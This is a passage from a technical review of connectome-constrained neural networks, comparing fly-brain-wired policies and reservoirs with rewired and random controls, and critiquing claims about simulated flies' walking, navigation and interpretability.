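Cho and colleagues found that their swaps reduced the share of reciprocal connections, where the receiving neuron also connects back to the sender, from 29.9% in the fly to about 0.5%. The shortest route from any leg sensor to an answer neuron, averaged over all the answer neurons, fell from 2.55 connections to 1.38. Other properties stayed almost the same. The inputs could still reach every answer neuron, so blocked signals don't explain why the rewired networks failed.

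The shorter sensory routes can't explain the result on addition, because the digits in that task go to randomly chosen neurons instead of the leg sensors. Reciprocity could matter in both tasks. When two neurons excite each other, activity can pass back and forth between them after the input has gone, which gives the network a simple memory. An adder has to combine its digits over 64 updates, and the language network has to retain the first event while the second arrives.

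Talpir and Schneidman (2026) provide some support in *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*. They trained all 4,096 possible networks of four neurons on all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs. Networks with mutually connected pairs or loops of three tended to learn more functions, even when compared with networks that had the same number of connections. In networks of up to 100 neurons, adding loops of three improved accuracy, mostly when connections were sparse. Graphs that let signals spread just as widely but had no such loops did poorly. However, the larger tests did not isolate the effect of mutually connected pairs, and each network ran for only three steps.

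*A Computational Perspective on the No-Strong-Loops Principle in Brain Networks*, however, reports that more reciprocity reduces a fixed reservoir's memory and the variety of its activity. A conference abstract, *Reciprocity controlled recurrent neural networks* (2025), reports the same effects in fixed reservoirs and finds that they worsen when the two connections in a reciprocal pair also have matching strengths.

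These results may be compatible. A reservoir's loops are fixed, while training in the KAIST network can strengthen useful loops and weaken harmful ones. Reservoir studies also usually rescale the weights in a way that penalises strong loops, as explained below. Reciprocity could therefore plausibly explain the difference between the fly's graph and the swapped graphs, but the swaps also destroyed clusters and other patterns. A direct test would swap mutual pairs as units, turning A ⇄ B and C ⇄ D into A ⇄ D and C ⇄ B, and swap one-way connections separately. If the resulting graphs matched the fly's, that would be strong evidence that reciprocity explains the difference. Cho and colleagues suggest controls of this kind but have not reported any.

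### When random wiring wins

Random rewiring improved performance in the visual model of Correig-Fraga and colleagues. The model passes images through the wiring of the fly's eye and brain for three steps and reads the answer from the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body. With the fly's original wiring, it distinguished circles from stars with 64% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 70% when the team kept each neuron's number of outputs but chose the targets at random.

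The likely reason is speed. The fly's connections are mostly short, so activity spreads gradually from the eye, whereas random connections cross the brain and activate nearly every neuron by the second step. Shortcuts to the Kenyon cells therefore help when the network has only three steps. The KAIST adder has 64 updates, enough for activity to travel longer routes, which may be part of the reason random rewiring hurt it.

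Correig-Fraga and colleagues argue that random wiring is an unfair opponent because long connections cost an animal energy and are harder to grow. They estimated the cost by multiplying each connection's synapse count by the distance between the two cell bodies, and built three more sets of controls:

- They removed connections from the random graphs until the total cost matched the fly's. These graphs still beat the fly's wiring on shapes and on judging which of two colours had more dots.
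- They shuffled synapses only among pairs of neurons at similar distances, which also preserved the mix of short and long connections. The fly's wiring did slightly better than these.
- They kept every neuron's partners and shuffled only the synapse counts among partners at similar distances. The fly's wiring did slightly better here too.

The team writes in the abstract that the biological network is more accurate at matched wiring cost. The first of these three controls contradicts that, since it has the same total wiring cost and is more accurate. The fly's wiring is more accurate only when the control also matches its mix of connection distances. That may be the right comparison for a question about evolution. But long connections carry no penalty in a simulated controller, so the unrestricted random graph, which was more accurate than the fly's wiring, is the more relevant comparison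 for choosing a robot's architecture.

### Reservoirs and the problem of scale

Doubts about the value of biological wiring predate the whole-brain fly maps. In *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks*, Pircher and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the wiring of a male *C. elegans* and of the human brain to classify images of handwritten digits and clothing, and compared them with random and small-world networks. Within each experiment, the networks' accuracies differed by less than five percentage points. In the unpruned networks, the worm's wiring was statistically indistinguishable from its own random version. Pircher and colleagues suggested that almost any structure can learn a task if the network is large enough. Their human connectome was much coarser than a fly's. It mapped links between brain regions without their directions, so they assigned the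 directions at random.

Recent reservoir studies mostly agree that brain-based and random networks have similar raw performance. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* describes reservoirs evolved over 3,000 generations to predict time series, some based on human brain maps and others with random connections. The best of each type did about equally well across six kinds of series.

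Biological wiring looks better when the measure is reliability. In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) tested a 297-neuron reservoir with the worm's wiring under 96 combinations of settings, such as the strength of the input and the speed at which activity fades. One of their measures was memory capacity, or how well a linear readout can recover earlier inputs from the present activity. Degree-preserving rewiring raised average performance, and so did shuffling the weights among existing connections, but the shuffled networks were more sensitive to the settings. A shuffled network would therefore be the better choice when the settings can be tuned carefully, though the worm's own wiring might be better otherwise.

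Part of this pattern may come from the way researchers prepare reservoirs. The spectral radius ρ of a weight matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which governs whether activity tends to grow or fade as it circulates. To make reservoirs comparable, researchers rescale each matrix W′ to the same target radius:

W = ( ρ_target / ρ_raw ) · W′

Suppose the worm's matrix has a spectral radius of 10 before rescaling (its raw radius) and a shuffled version has 5. Rescaling both to a radius of 1 divides the worm's weights by 10 and the shuffled weights by 5, so the shuffled network ends up with weights twice as strong, although the shuffle itself only moved them around. Churchland and colleagues found that lower raw radius went with higher performance and greater sensitivity across their controls, and they say their design can't separate the effect of structure from that of scale.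 Strong reciprocal loops raise the raw radius, so rescaling weakens all the other connections too, which could be why reciprocity looks harmful in reservoirs.

In the map they used, the neurons of the worm's pharynx, its feeding organ, form a group with no connections to the rest of the network. Another side effect of their rewiring is that swaps connect this group to the rest, which may improve the scores by putting isolated neurons to use.

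Fly wiring shows similar reliability. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026) compares reservoirs based on the fly connectome with random networks of the same sparsity on eight tasks. The fly-based reservoirs kept more of their performance when neurons were removed or when the input and recurrent weights were rescaled. The researchers attribute this to an excess of nodes that feed back onto themselves. That can't be what helped the KAIST network, because it has only 101 self-connections and the rewiring kept them all.

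### Unconstrained recurrent policies and interpretability

None of the FlyGM baselines is an ordinary recurrent network that can learn all its connections. The multilayer network has no memory, the graph controls have fixed connections, and the spiking network retains information only in the charge of each unit. Because FlyGM has feedback, as a living fly's brain does, the obvious comparison is with a recurrent network of adjustable size that uses the same encoder and training. Nobody has published that comparison for a whole-brain walking policy. The KAIST study includes an unconstrained recurrent network, but its networks do not control a body.

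A few control studies include an unconstrained network for comparison. Among the studies described earlier, Hasani and colleagues used an LSTM, and the FLYNN-LiDAR study compared its image networks with a GRU. *Brain topology improved spiking neural network for efficient reinforcement learning* uses multilayer networks or LSTMs as an upper benchmark for spiking policies whose wiring comes from maps of brain regions. On four simulated control tasks, one of those maps, called NET-46, beat a random network with the same number of regions and connections. However, the team had already picked NET-46 as the best of three brain maps, so a fair test would have compared it with the best of three random networks.

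Even fewer comparisons measure interpretability. Jin and colleagues report that activity in FlyGM differs between classes of neurons, while in a policy trained on the Erdős–Rényi graph it looks nearly uniform. They did not repeat the analysis on the rewired graph, the comparison that could show whether the difference depends on the fly's particular connections. Cho and colleagues swapped the sensory events between test examples, which cut the fly graph's score from 60.94% to 19.27% on a subset of the language tests and the rewired graphs' score from 41.80% to 13.02%. This shows that both kinds of network use the sensory input, but it does not identify which neurons their scores depend on.

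*Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* reports that in fly-based reservoirs, a node's importance for a task correlated with its number of connections, the clustering around it and its feedback onto itself. These correlations were stronger than in random networks, so a person with only the wiring diagram could better guess which nodes matter in the fly-based network. The random networks were matched only for sparsity, so the difference may again be due to hubs.

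The study by Wang and colleagues described earlier is still the fairest published comparison of interpretability between policies, but the wiring of its small sparse network does not come from a measured connectome.

Unconstrained recurrent policies are also less opaque than advocates of connectome constraints tend to assume. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) used PPO to train recurrent networks to stop at a rewarded place on a track, sometimes without any visible cue. The first two principal components of the units' activity, the patterns that account for the most variation, followed the agent's position. When the researchers held these components at values normally seen near the reward, the agent stopped all along the track, and when they held them at values for distant places, it never stopped.

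Hawes and Nolan also tested where that simple account fails. The first four components were enough to track position, but nearly perfect performance needed 15. The sixth accounted for only 4.1% of the variation, yet holding it fixed cut performance by 93% when cues were absent. Although none of the units in these networks has a biological name, Hawes and Nolan still found variables they could manipulate to steer the agent. No published study has run tests like these on a connectome policy, a thoroughly rewired one and an unconstrained recurrent one, and compared how well the resulting explanations predict the effect of new interventions. That comparison is needed to show that a connectome makes a policy easier to explain.

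## How sensors and motors are attached to the network

Explanations of a connectome policy usually rely on its neurons' names, but a name is informative about the policy only if the unit's inputs and outputs match those of the real neuron. In the four-neuron touch circuit, for example, neuron I with a threshold of 4 is active only when something touches both sides of the animal. If a modeller connects L to a light meter and R to a thermometer, the same wiring makes neuron I respond to light and warmth together, and calling it a touch neuron would be a mistake. Similarly, neuron O moves the animal's body, but if a trained decoder gives it a negative weight, a robot may stop whenever O is active.

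The interface maps sensor readings to inputs to the network, and the network's activity to commands for the joints or motors. The table compares the interfaces of three trained systems with those of two systems with untrained brain models. Eon Systems built one of these two and describes it in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues describe the other in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026).

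| System | Signals in | Signals out | Trained parts of the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | The same 32-number summary goes to every afferent neuron | A decoder turns the activity of all the brain's efferent neurons into joint and foot commands | Encoder, gate and decoder |
| FLYNN-LiDAR | Images go to photoreceptors, contact to touch bristles, goal direction to the antennae and LiDAR to other head bristles | Descending neurons set speed and heading | Input gains, a small "wind" network and the readout |
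| Digital sphinx | Random mixtures of body readings go to a worm's sensory neurons | A decoder turns the activity of worm motor neurons into leg torques | Decoder |
| Eon's fly | Taste goes to taste neurons and dust to touch neurons in the antennae | A few neurons adjust ready-made body controllers | None, but the walking controllers are pre-trained |
| Minnick and colleagues | Odours go to smell neurons and approaching objects to visual neurons | Leg motor neurons set the size of ready-made steps, and other neurons adjust turning | None |

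### Where the names stop matching

FlyGM sends the same signal to every afferent neuron, whether that neuron serves vision or touch in the fly. Jin and colleagues chose this design because encoding the observations separately for each neuron would take a lot of computation. But it makes ablations hard to interpret. If silencing the visual neurons made FlyGM stumble, the cause might be the loss of leg signals that those neurons also carried.

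FlyGM's output decoder has to replace the missing nerve cord. Cheong, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, found that descending neurons seldom connect directly to motor neurons. Most commands first pass through circuits within the cord, which seem to include separate groups for walking and flight.

FlyGM's decoder can also move the legs using signals from neurons that have no role in leg movement in a real fly. Dorkenwald and colleagues list motor, endocrine and descending neurons as the brain's outputs. These include endocrine neurons, which release hormones, and a motor neuron that extends the proboscis.

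In FLYNN's interface, the neurons' roles match their names much more closely. According to Mahzarnia and Jamshidi, camera pixels enter at the positions of the matching photoreceptors, and the readout uses only descending neurons. The main exception in the original version is the goal direction, which enters through Johnston's organ, a sense organ in the antenna that responds to wind and sound.

The LiDAR extension sends the left side of the scan to 18 bristle neurons on the left of the head and the right side to 19 on the right. This preserves the side and order of the readings, but not what they measure. A bristle responds to something very close to the head, whereas the scanner also responds to walls several metres away. Training also adjusts all the weights downstream, so neurons that process touch in the fly can become distance detectors in the robot. This is fine for a robot, but it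 makes the neurons' activity a poor basis for predictions about flies.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In early March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. According to Carboncopies, a nonprofit that supports brain emulation research, the company's chief executive then appeared to confirm that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain model in the video could control a body when it seemed to have no nerve cord.

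According to Eon Systems' own account of its demonstration, existing controllers trained to imitate walking flies move the legs. The brain model adjusts these controllers through a few neurons, including DNa01 and DNa02 for turning and oDN1 for speed, and the team chose the size of each adjustment by hand. These neurons have similar roles in real flies, so their names are somewhat informative. But the realistic steps come from the controllers and are not evidence that the brain model is right. The company also calls the activity of the model's visual neurons somewhat "decorative", because it has little effect on behaviour, and says that the demonstration doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

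*The digital sphinx*, the University of Washington team's response, used the same simulated fly body as FlyGM and set the worm network's fixed weights from synapse counts and transmitter signs. The body supplies 148 readings of its leg and body angles and their rates of change. Each of the worm's 82 sensory neurons receives a random mixture of these readings, regardless of what it senses in a worm, so a neuron that detects chemicals may receive leg angles. The mixtures stay fixed, so nothing is learned on the input side.

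A trained network with a bottleneck of 16 numbers converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into torques for 42 leg actuators. It was trained with PPO to reproduce the joint movements of real walking flies. The resulting joint movements and coordination between legs were highly realistic, even though a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons.

The team's argument runs roughly as follows:

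1. Many properties of a fly's neurons are unknown, and so are many details of how they connect to its muscles and sense organs. Modellers often train an artificial network to fill these gaps.
2. If the simulated animal then moves like a real one, people tend to conclude that the model is roughly right.
3. The sphinx moves like a real fly, although its brain and its interface are wrong by design.
4. Realistic movement is therefore not enough to show that a model's brain or interface is right.

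One working counterexample is enough to support this conclusion. The team also makes a stronger claim, that an unrealistic interface makes a model meaningless even when its brain and body are each accurate. The sphinx can't test this claim because its brain is wrong too. FlyGM is closer to this case, since it combines a fly's brain and a fly's body with an interface built without regard to what the neurons sense. It walks well, but nobody has shown that its units behave like the neurons they are named after.

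### The reviewers' objections

eLife's three reviewers mostly agree with the warning but think that the team did too little to support it.

The reviewers' clearest complaint is the missing comparison with a random network. One suggests replacing the worm's network in turn with a random recurrent network, a shuffled worm connectome and some other simple dynamical system. If these all produced equally good walking, the worm's particular wiring would be irrelevant. An even simpler control would remove the worm network and send the mixed readings straight to the decoder. The sphinx's original walking expert has no recurrent connections, so the sphinx may not need a recurrent network to walk.

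Another reviewer suggested that the decoder turns a worm's rhythm into steps, which would give it a job like that of the circuits between a fly's rhythm generator and its muscles. However, researchers dispute whether the worm's nerve cord can generate a rhythm without sensory feedback. In *Potential role of a ventral nerve cord central pattern generator*, Olivares, Izquierdo and Beer (2018) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for neuron properties that would match recordings from worms. The sphinx team did no such search and attributes the cycling of the worm neurons to signals from the fly's moving legs. They could check this by holding the sensory input constant. If the cycling stopped, that would show that the worm network was not generating it.

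The same reviewer suspects that walking is an unusually easy test, since many different circuits can produce a rhythm. A worm network might have more trouble with visual navigation. Another reviewer points out that imitating a short stretch of movement may not be very complex.

One review also argues that the criticism of Eon applies to published research that uses reinforcement learning to fill in unknown parameters. It arguably applies more directly to that research, because FlyGM and the sphinx both rely on a trained decoder, while Eon's team set the links between brain and controllers by hand. According to the reviewer, modellers defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the tuning that happens as an animal develops. That defence is reasonable for connections inside the nervous system, but weaker for a decoder that has no counterpart in the animal.

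The paper also gives no test for telling a meaningful model from a meaningless one. One reviewer wonders whether a meaningful solution would use only a few neurons, whereas the sphinx uses many. That criterion seems too easy to satisfy, because a modeller can reduce the number of active neurons by penalising activity during training. A better test would compare the model with facts about named neurons that were not used to build it. For instance, if sugar-sensing neurons make a real fly extend its proboscis, stimulating them in the model should activate the corresponding motor neuron, and shuffling the wiring should abolish the response.

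### An untrained brain and nerve cord

Minnick and colleagues ran tests of this kind on a simulation in which they trained nothing. They used BANC, the female map that includes the nerve cord, so signals can travel from sensory neurons to leg motor neurons without a decoder. Each of the model's 172,433 units has a voltage v and an input g, which follow

20 · dv/dt = −52 − v + g

5 · dg/dt = −g

with voltage in millivolts and time in milliseconds. When v exceeds −45, the neuron fires and v returns to −52. A spike that arrives through n excitatory synapses adds 0.275 · n to g, and one that arrives through inhibitory synapses subtracts the same amount. At these values, it takes a connection of about 160 synapses for one spike to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections are far weaker, so a neuron usually needs several inputs close together.

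The parameters come from a brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Shiu's team chose the value 0.275 so that sugar would activate MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis. The model therefore involves some tuning, but only of a single number and on a different fly's map.

Minnick and colleagues chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down the criteria for success before testing them. For each pathway, they stimulated one group of neurons, recorded another, and repeated the test on a rewired network that kept each neuron's number of connections, signs and synapse counts. Seven pathways met the criteria in the original network but not in the rewired one. Sugar neurons activated MN9, which is not very surprising given how Shiu's team set the weight. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed that response, as they do in flies. The suppression is better evidence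 because the team had predicted that the model would not reproduce it.

Some of the failures are just as useful. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, did not activate the motor neuron it normally drives. The map omits the electrical connections that link these two neurons in the animal. When the team added a connection equivalent to 104 chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded. In a trained policy, other connections could have compensated for the missing ones, and an investigator might never have noticed the gap.

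Two of the seven successes, however, depend on a questionable criterion. In a walking fly, the neuron DNa02 causes a turn towards its own side by shortening the strides there. In the model, with no background activity, it instead increased the activity of leg motor neurons on that side, which would turn the simulated body the wrong way. It passed because its criterion required an increase, as did the criterion for PFL3, another steering neuron. Adding weak background activity gave the motor neurons activity that DNa02 could reduce. It did so on its own side, as it should, but narrowly missed the threshold for a reliable effect.

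The team then connected the network to a simulated body and had it search for odours in nine arenas with a total of 32 sources. A fixed rule compares the smell on the left and right to work out which way to turn. The connectome supplies a number, v_odour, that controls how strongly the fly turns and whether it turns towards the odour or away. v_odour is the activity of the mushroom body's approach-promoting output neurons minus that of its avoidance-promoting ones, divided by a constant. It averages 1.41 in the intact network.

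| Network | Sources reached in nine arenas, of 32 | Sources reached in a separate test, of 3 | Same test with v_odour fixed at 1.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.25 | 3.00 | Not tested |
| Rewired | 5.80 | 0.10 | 2.55 |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 | 0.00 | 3.00 |

A random walk reached 2.20 of the 32 sources. In the separate test, the fly still reached 2.55 of 3 sources after the same number of neurons was disconnected at random, so the effect of the mushroom body lesion isn't just due to the number of neurons disconnected. Sensory feedback also matters. When the team replayed the intact fly's leg commands from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees, without using the network's output, the body reached about 2% of the sources. With feedback, it reached 94% from the same position.

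The last column of the table suggests a weaker conclusion than that of Minnick and colleagues, who attribute the navigation to the measured wiring. A constant can replace the mushroom body's entire contribution in this test, because the fixed rule already determines the direction of the turn. The rewired network fails largely because its v_odour averages 0.11, but the constant that scales v_odour comes from the intact network. The team recalibrated this constant for another modified version of the model but not for the rewired one, which might have navigated much better with its own scale.

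They also let the model learn. In a fly, pairing an odour with punishment weakens synapses in the mushroom body and makes the fly avoid that odour. When the team weakened the corresponding synapses during the search, none of 20 simulated flies reached the odour source, and they turned away from it. But the punishment signal had the same effect when there was no odour. In the model, about two thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons fired without any odour, whereas in a real fly an odour activates only 5–10% of them.

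The team traced most of this excess activity to one class of excitatory neurons in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell. Reducing the strength of these neurons' output to 15% corrected the excess, and the simulated flies then learned to avoid the odour only when it came with punishment. The adjustment is plausible because in real flies these neurons excite their partners largely through electrical synapses, whereas the model uses strong chemical ones. Still, the most convincing learning result comes from a model that needed this adjustment.

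Avoiding training also limits what the model can do. The body's own controller generates the steps, and the leg motor neurons only change the size of those steps. Stimulating MDN, a neuron that makes real flies walk backwards, activates some of the right-hand and front leg motor neurons, but the controller can only turn that activity into forward steps.

### A candidate circuit for the walking rhythm

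A simulation from the sphinx team's laboratories does address where the steps come from. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, looked for a circuit that turns a steady command into a rhythm. They simulated 4,604 neurons involved in controlling the front legs, using a map of the male nerve cord. Each neuron's firing rate r_i follows

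τ_i · dr_i/dt = max( 0, m_i · tanh( a_i · x_i / m_i ) ) − r_i

x_i = I_i + b · Σ_j w_ij · r_j − θ_i

Here I_i is external input, w_ij is the signed synapse count and b is a constant. The team drew the time constant τ_i, the maximum rate m_i, the gain a_i and the threshold θ_i at random from realistic ranges, and repeated the main simulations 1,024 times with new values. A rhythm that appears in most runs is unlikely to depend on a particular set of parameter values, and it cannot have been learned from demonstrations of walking.

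They stimulated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time, and only 37 produced strongly rhythmic activity in leg motor neurons. One of the best was DNg100, which was already known to make even headless flies walk. To find the source of its rhythm, they removed neurons from the nerve cord one by one and restored any whose removal stopped the rhythm. In 62% of the attempts, the same three neurons remained: two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1).

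The cycle starts when DNg100 excites E1. E1 excites E2 through 539 synapses, and E2 excites I1, which inhibits E1 through 531 synapses and E2 through 172. As E1 and E2 fall silent, I1 loses its input and stops inhibiting them. DNg100 is still active, so the cycle begins again. In the full simulation, silencing either E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 didn't, because other inhibitory neurons could take its place. A second map, from a female, gave a four-neuron circuit with the same E1 and E2 but a different inhibitory neuron.

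Experiments on headless flies supported two of the simulation's predictions. Stronger stimulation of DNg100 made the flies step faster, although the increase from medium to high light intensity was not significant. Stimulating DNb08, a cell type whose function nobody had studied, also produced rhythmic leg movements, but these looked more like searching or flailing than walking. The experiments did not directly test the three-neuron circuit. Researchers would have to silence E1 or E2 in flies, and they still need new genetic lines to do that. Such a test is important because simple connectome simulations are better suited to predictions about populations than about single cells, as Kyllmann and Keesey caution.

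According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, Salil Bidaye's team independently found a partly matching circuit by tracing connections from descending neurons. This circuit has five neurons, one of which is also in the three-neuron circuit, and it connects to neurons that inhibit the opposite side, which could explain how left and right legs alternate. In *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, the team provides evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator, whose natural period appears when feedback from the leg is reduced.

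FlyGM can't identify a circuit like this, because its map lacks the nerve cord and its demonstrations already contained the rhythm. It can, however, keep a whole body upright and steer it through a turn. The simulation by Pugliese and colleagues has no body and doesn't produce a tripod gait or consistent timing between the left and right legs. Some motor neurons that are probably important for walking also stay silent.

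Researchers could combine some of these strengths by training a network that includes the nerve cord and attaching each motor neuron to the muscle it controls. But only some of the fly's thousands of sensory and motor neurons have been matched to their sense organs and muscles, and the available body models still simplify the muscles. Anyone building such a policy now would have to guess part of how the network connects to the body.

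## Reading activity by cell class and pathway

An investigator can record every unit of a trained policy at every time step, which nobody can yet do in a living fly, but the recordings are hard to interpret. FlyGM produces about 4.5 million numbers per control step, 32 for each of its 139,246 neurons. Investigators can use anatomical labels to organise these numbers, either by grouping neurons by class or by following a signal along a known pathway.

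### Methods that need no labels

Researchers have for years studied recurrent networks whose units have no names. They often start with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the units' joint activity varies most, and plot the network's state along the first two or three. They may also train a decoder, often a weighted sum of the units' activity, to predict something like walking speed. If the decoder succeeds, the activity contains that information, but the network may not use it.

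Another common method is to look for fixed points, states that stay the same from one step to the next while the input is constant. If F is the network's update and h\* is a fixed point, then F(h\*) = h\*, and a small displacement δ from it changes roughly as

δ(t+1) = J · δ(t)

where J is the matrix of F's derivatives at h\*. Along a direction where J has an eigenvalue of 0.9, the displacement shrinks by a tenth at each step. With 1.1 it grows by a tenth, and complex eigenvalues make the state rotate. The need for constant input is awkward for a policy, since a walking body changes the network's input all the time.

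In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks of 50 to 200 units to imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states. Without input, the activity settled at a single fixed point, and analysing the network around that point explained little. With random input, PCA showed the activity circling along closed loops and lingering in slow regions, each associated with a different output. By measuring how long the output took to change from each starting state, the team found a small set of "kick neurons" that start the switches, and they confirmed their role by intervening on them.

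Torre and colleagues could name their kick neurons only after working out what the neurons do. In a connectome-constrained network, the units already have names from the wiring map, which makes networks easier to compare. Renumbering the units of an unconstrained recurrent network, along with their weights, does not change its behaviour, so unit 40 in one trained copy has no obvious counterpart in another. But every policy built on the FlyWire map has a unit for the steering neuron DNa02, and an investigator can compare that unit across copies or with recordings from the real cell.

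### Following a signal through labelled regions

Minnick and colleagues' untrained simulation of the brain and nerve cord is a good test of how much one can infer about activity from the wiring. They stimulated the smell receptors with a 60-millisecond odour pulse and recorded when each region responded. The signal reached the lateral horn, a centre for smell, and the descending neurons within 12 milliseconds, the mushroom body within 18 and the leg motor neurons within 24. Neurons separated from the receptors by fewer connections tended to fire earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

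However, that correlation covers only the 6,775 neurons that fired, which are 4% of the neurons reachable through connections from the receptors. The wiring predicted the order of events along the active routes fairly well, but it was poor at predicting which routes would be active.

The team also stimulated each of 24 labelled regions in turn and recorded the others. Of the 552 possible pairs, 334 have at least one synapse from the first region to the second, but only 139 showed a noticeable response. Response strength had a correlation of 0.65 with the number of excitatory synapses and 0.56 with the number of all synapses, so knowing which synapses were excitatory improved the prediction. Some of the strongest responses were between regions with no direct connection, such as the smell receptors and the mushroom body, which are linked through the antennal lobe.

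This sort of map is informative because the team controlled where each signal started. In a walking policy, all the regions are active together, so a recording alone isn't enough to determine which regions drive which others.

### How FlyGM's activity maps are made

Jin and colleagues recorded FlyGM during a 680-millisecond sequence in which the fly walks straight, slows down, pauses, speeds up and turns. They made the main activity map in four steps.

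First, they used PCA to reduce each neuron's 32 channels to one number, which they call its representation intensity. If p is the direction of greatest variation across the channels, the intensity of neuron v is

s_v(t) = p · ( h_v(t) − h̄ )

where h̄ is the average state. To see what this can hide, suppose there are only two channels, p is (0.8, 0.6) and h̄ is zero. A neuron in state (5, 0) gets an intensity of 4. A neuron in state (3, −4) gets 0, although its state is just as far from the average. If the second neuron swung back and forth between (3, −4) and (−3, 4), it would look constant. PCA could equally well have returned −p, so a high intensity doesn't necessarily mean a more active neuron. Jin and colleagues don't report how much of the variation the one remaining channel captures.

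They then clipped the values at the 5th and 95th percentiles and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so that a few extreme values don't hide the differences among the rest. It's unclear whether they did this for each neuron separately or for the whole network. If they did it for each neuron, one that barely changes would appear to vary as much as one that changes a lot.

They then sampled neurons from each class, since otherwise the optic classes would fill the map. They included up to 100 of the 106 motor neurons but at most 1,500 of the more than 77,000 optic neurons, so each optic row represents about 50 neurons. The map shows at most 3,020 neurons, about 2% of the network.

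Finally, they reordered the neurons within each class so that those with similar activity sit next to each other. For each pair of neurons they calculated

S_ij = 0.7 · cos( x_i , x_j ) + 0.3 · d_ij

where x_i is the activity of neuron i over time and d_ij is the normalised distance between the two activities. From these scores they built a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Its second eigenvector gives each neuron a position on a line, with similar neurons close together, and they sorted by that position.

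The published similarity formula appears to be wrong because it raises the score as distance increases. Two neurons with identical activity would score 0.7, while two with the same pattern at very different strengths could score up to 1. The code may use a corrected version. Either way, sorting neurons within a class makes the class look more orderly than a random order would, so smooth bands are weak evidence that its neurons work together, but this sorting can't create differences between classes.

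### Does the fly's wiring produce the pattern?

In the map, sensory, central and motor classes have different activity. When the fly changes what it is doing, neurons of the same class respond fairly consistently, but the classes respond differently from one another. Jin and colleagues made the same map for a policy trained on an Erdős–Rényi random graph, and it was nearly uniform. They conclude that the separation in FlyGM comes from the biological wiring.

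The random-graph control rules out the possibility that the plotting method produces the separation by itself. But one would expect uniform activity from a random graph, whatever the brain is like. Each neuron in it draws its inputs from the whole network, so about 14% come from afferent neurons, 85% from intrinsic ones and 1% from efferent ones, whether the neuron is labelled "motor" or "optic". The labels are unrelated to the wiring except where the interface attaches, so there is little reason for the classes to differ.

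Almost any graph in which different classes have different partners could produce some separation. The obvious next control is the degree-preserving graph, which has not yet been analyzed this way. A stricter control would swap only connections that join the same two classes, so that each class kept its number of connections to every other class. If the separation survived those swaps, the wiring between classes would be enough to explain it, without the exact connections between neurons.

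The interface also separates the classes by design, because observations enter only through afferent neurons and the decoder reads only efferent ones. Training can therefore push the two groups to behave differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random policy apparently had the same interface and showed no clear separation. In the fly's graph, the wiring can add to the interface's effect, since classes close to the afferent neurons receive the sensory signal earlier and less mixed. The same could happen in a rewired graph that kept the broad plan.

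The random policy also controls the body badly, as its heading errors showed. A fly that doesn't slow down, pause and turn cleanly gives its network no clear changes to respond to. Jin and colleagues could remove this difference in input by recording FlyGM's observations and feeding the same recording to both networks. The rewired policy would be a better comparison here too, since it steers much better.

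Nor is there a number for how separate the classes are. One option is the share of the variation that lies between classes:

η² = Σ_k n_k · ( m_k − m )² / Σ_v ( s_v − m )²

Here m_k is the average intensity of class k, n_k is its number of neurons and m is the overall average. η² is 0 when all classes have the same average and 1 when the neurons within each class all have the same intensity. Calculating η² for all 32 channels, over several training runs and with each type of graph, would measure differences between classes that have so far been judged by eye. It would also show whether the random policy's classes behave alike or differ in channels that PCA discarded.

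Minnick and colleagues come closest to supplying the missing control. They recorded activity by brain region in their simulated fly, with the original wiring and with their degree-preserving rewiring. With the original wiring, mushroom body neurons fired an average of 1.93 times per 50-millisecond step, and lateral horn neurons 1.30 times. After rewiring, these averages fell to 0.006 and 0.018, although the smell receptors received the same input. Activity in these regions therefore depended on more than the number of connections.

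That result doesn't apply very well to FlyGM. Minnick and colleagues didn't train their model, and training might have restored activity in a region that went quiet after rewiring. The high activity before rewiring also came partly from the model's overactive antennal lobe, where the rewiring probably broke a self-sustaining loop.

### The comparison with living flies

Jin and colleagues write that FlyGM's patterns are consistent with experimental findings, and cite two imaging studies of behaving flies. They present no correlation, matched cell types or shared behavioural sequence, so the claim is too loose to count as a test.

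In *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain*, Schaffer, Mishra and colleagues (2023) imaged the upper third of the central brain and followed about 1,400 individual cells per fly. Most cells' activity tracked running. In one fly, the average activity of all the cells correlated with running at 0.90 after the team smoothed the running record over about six seconds. Grooming had a much weaker effect on activity. The activity that behaviour did not explain came largely from small local groups of cells, which may correspond to cell types.

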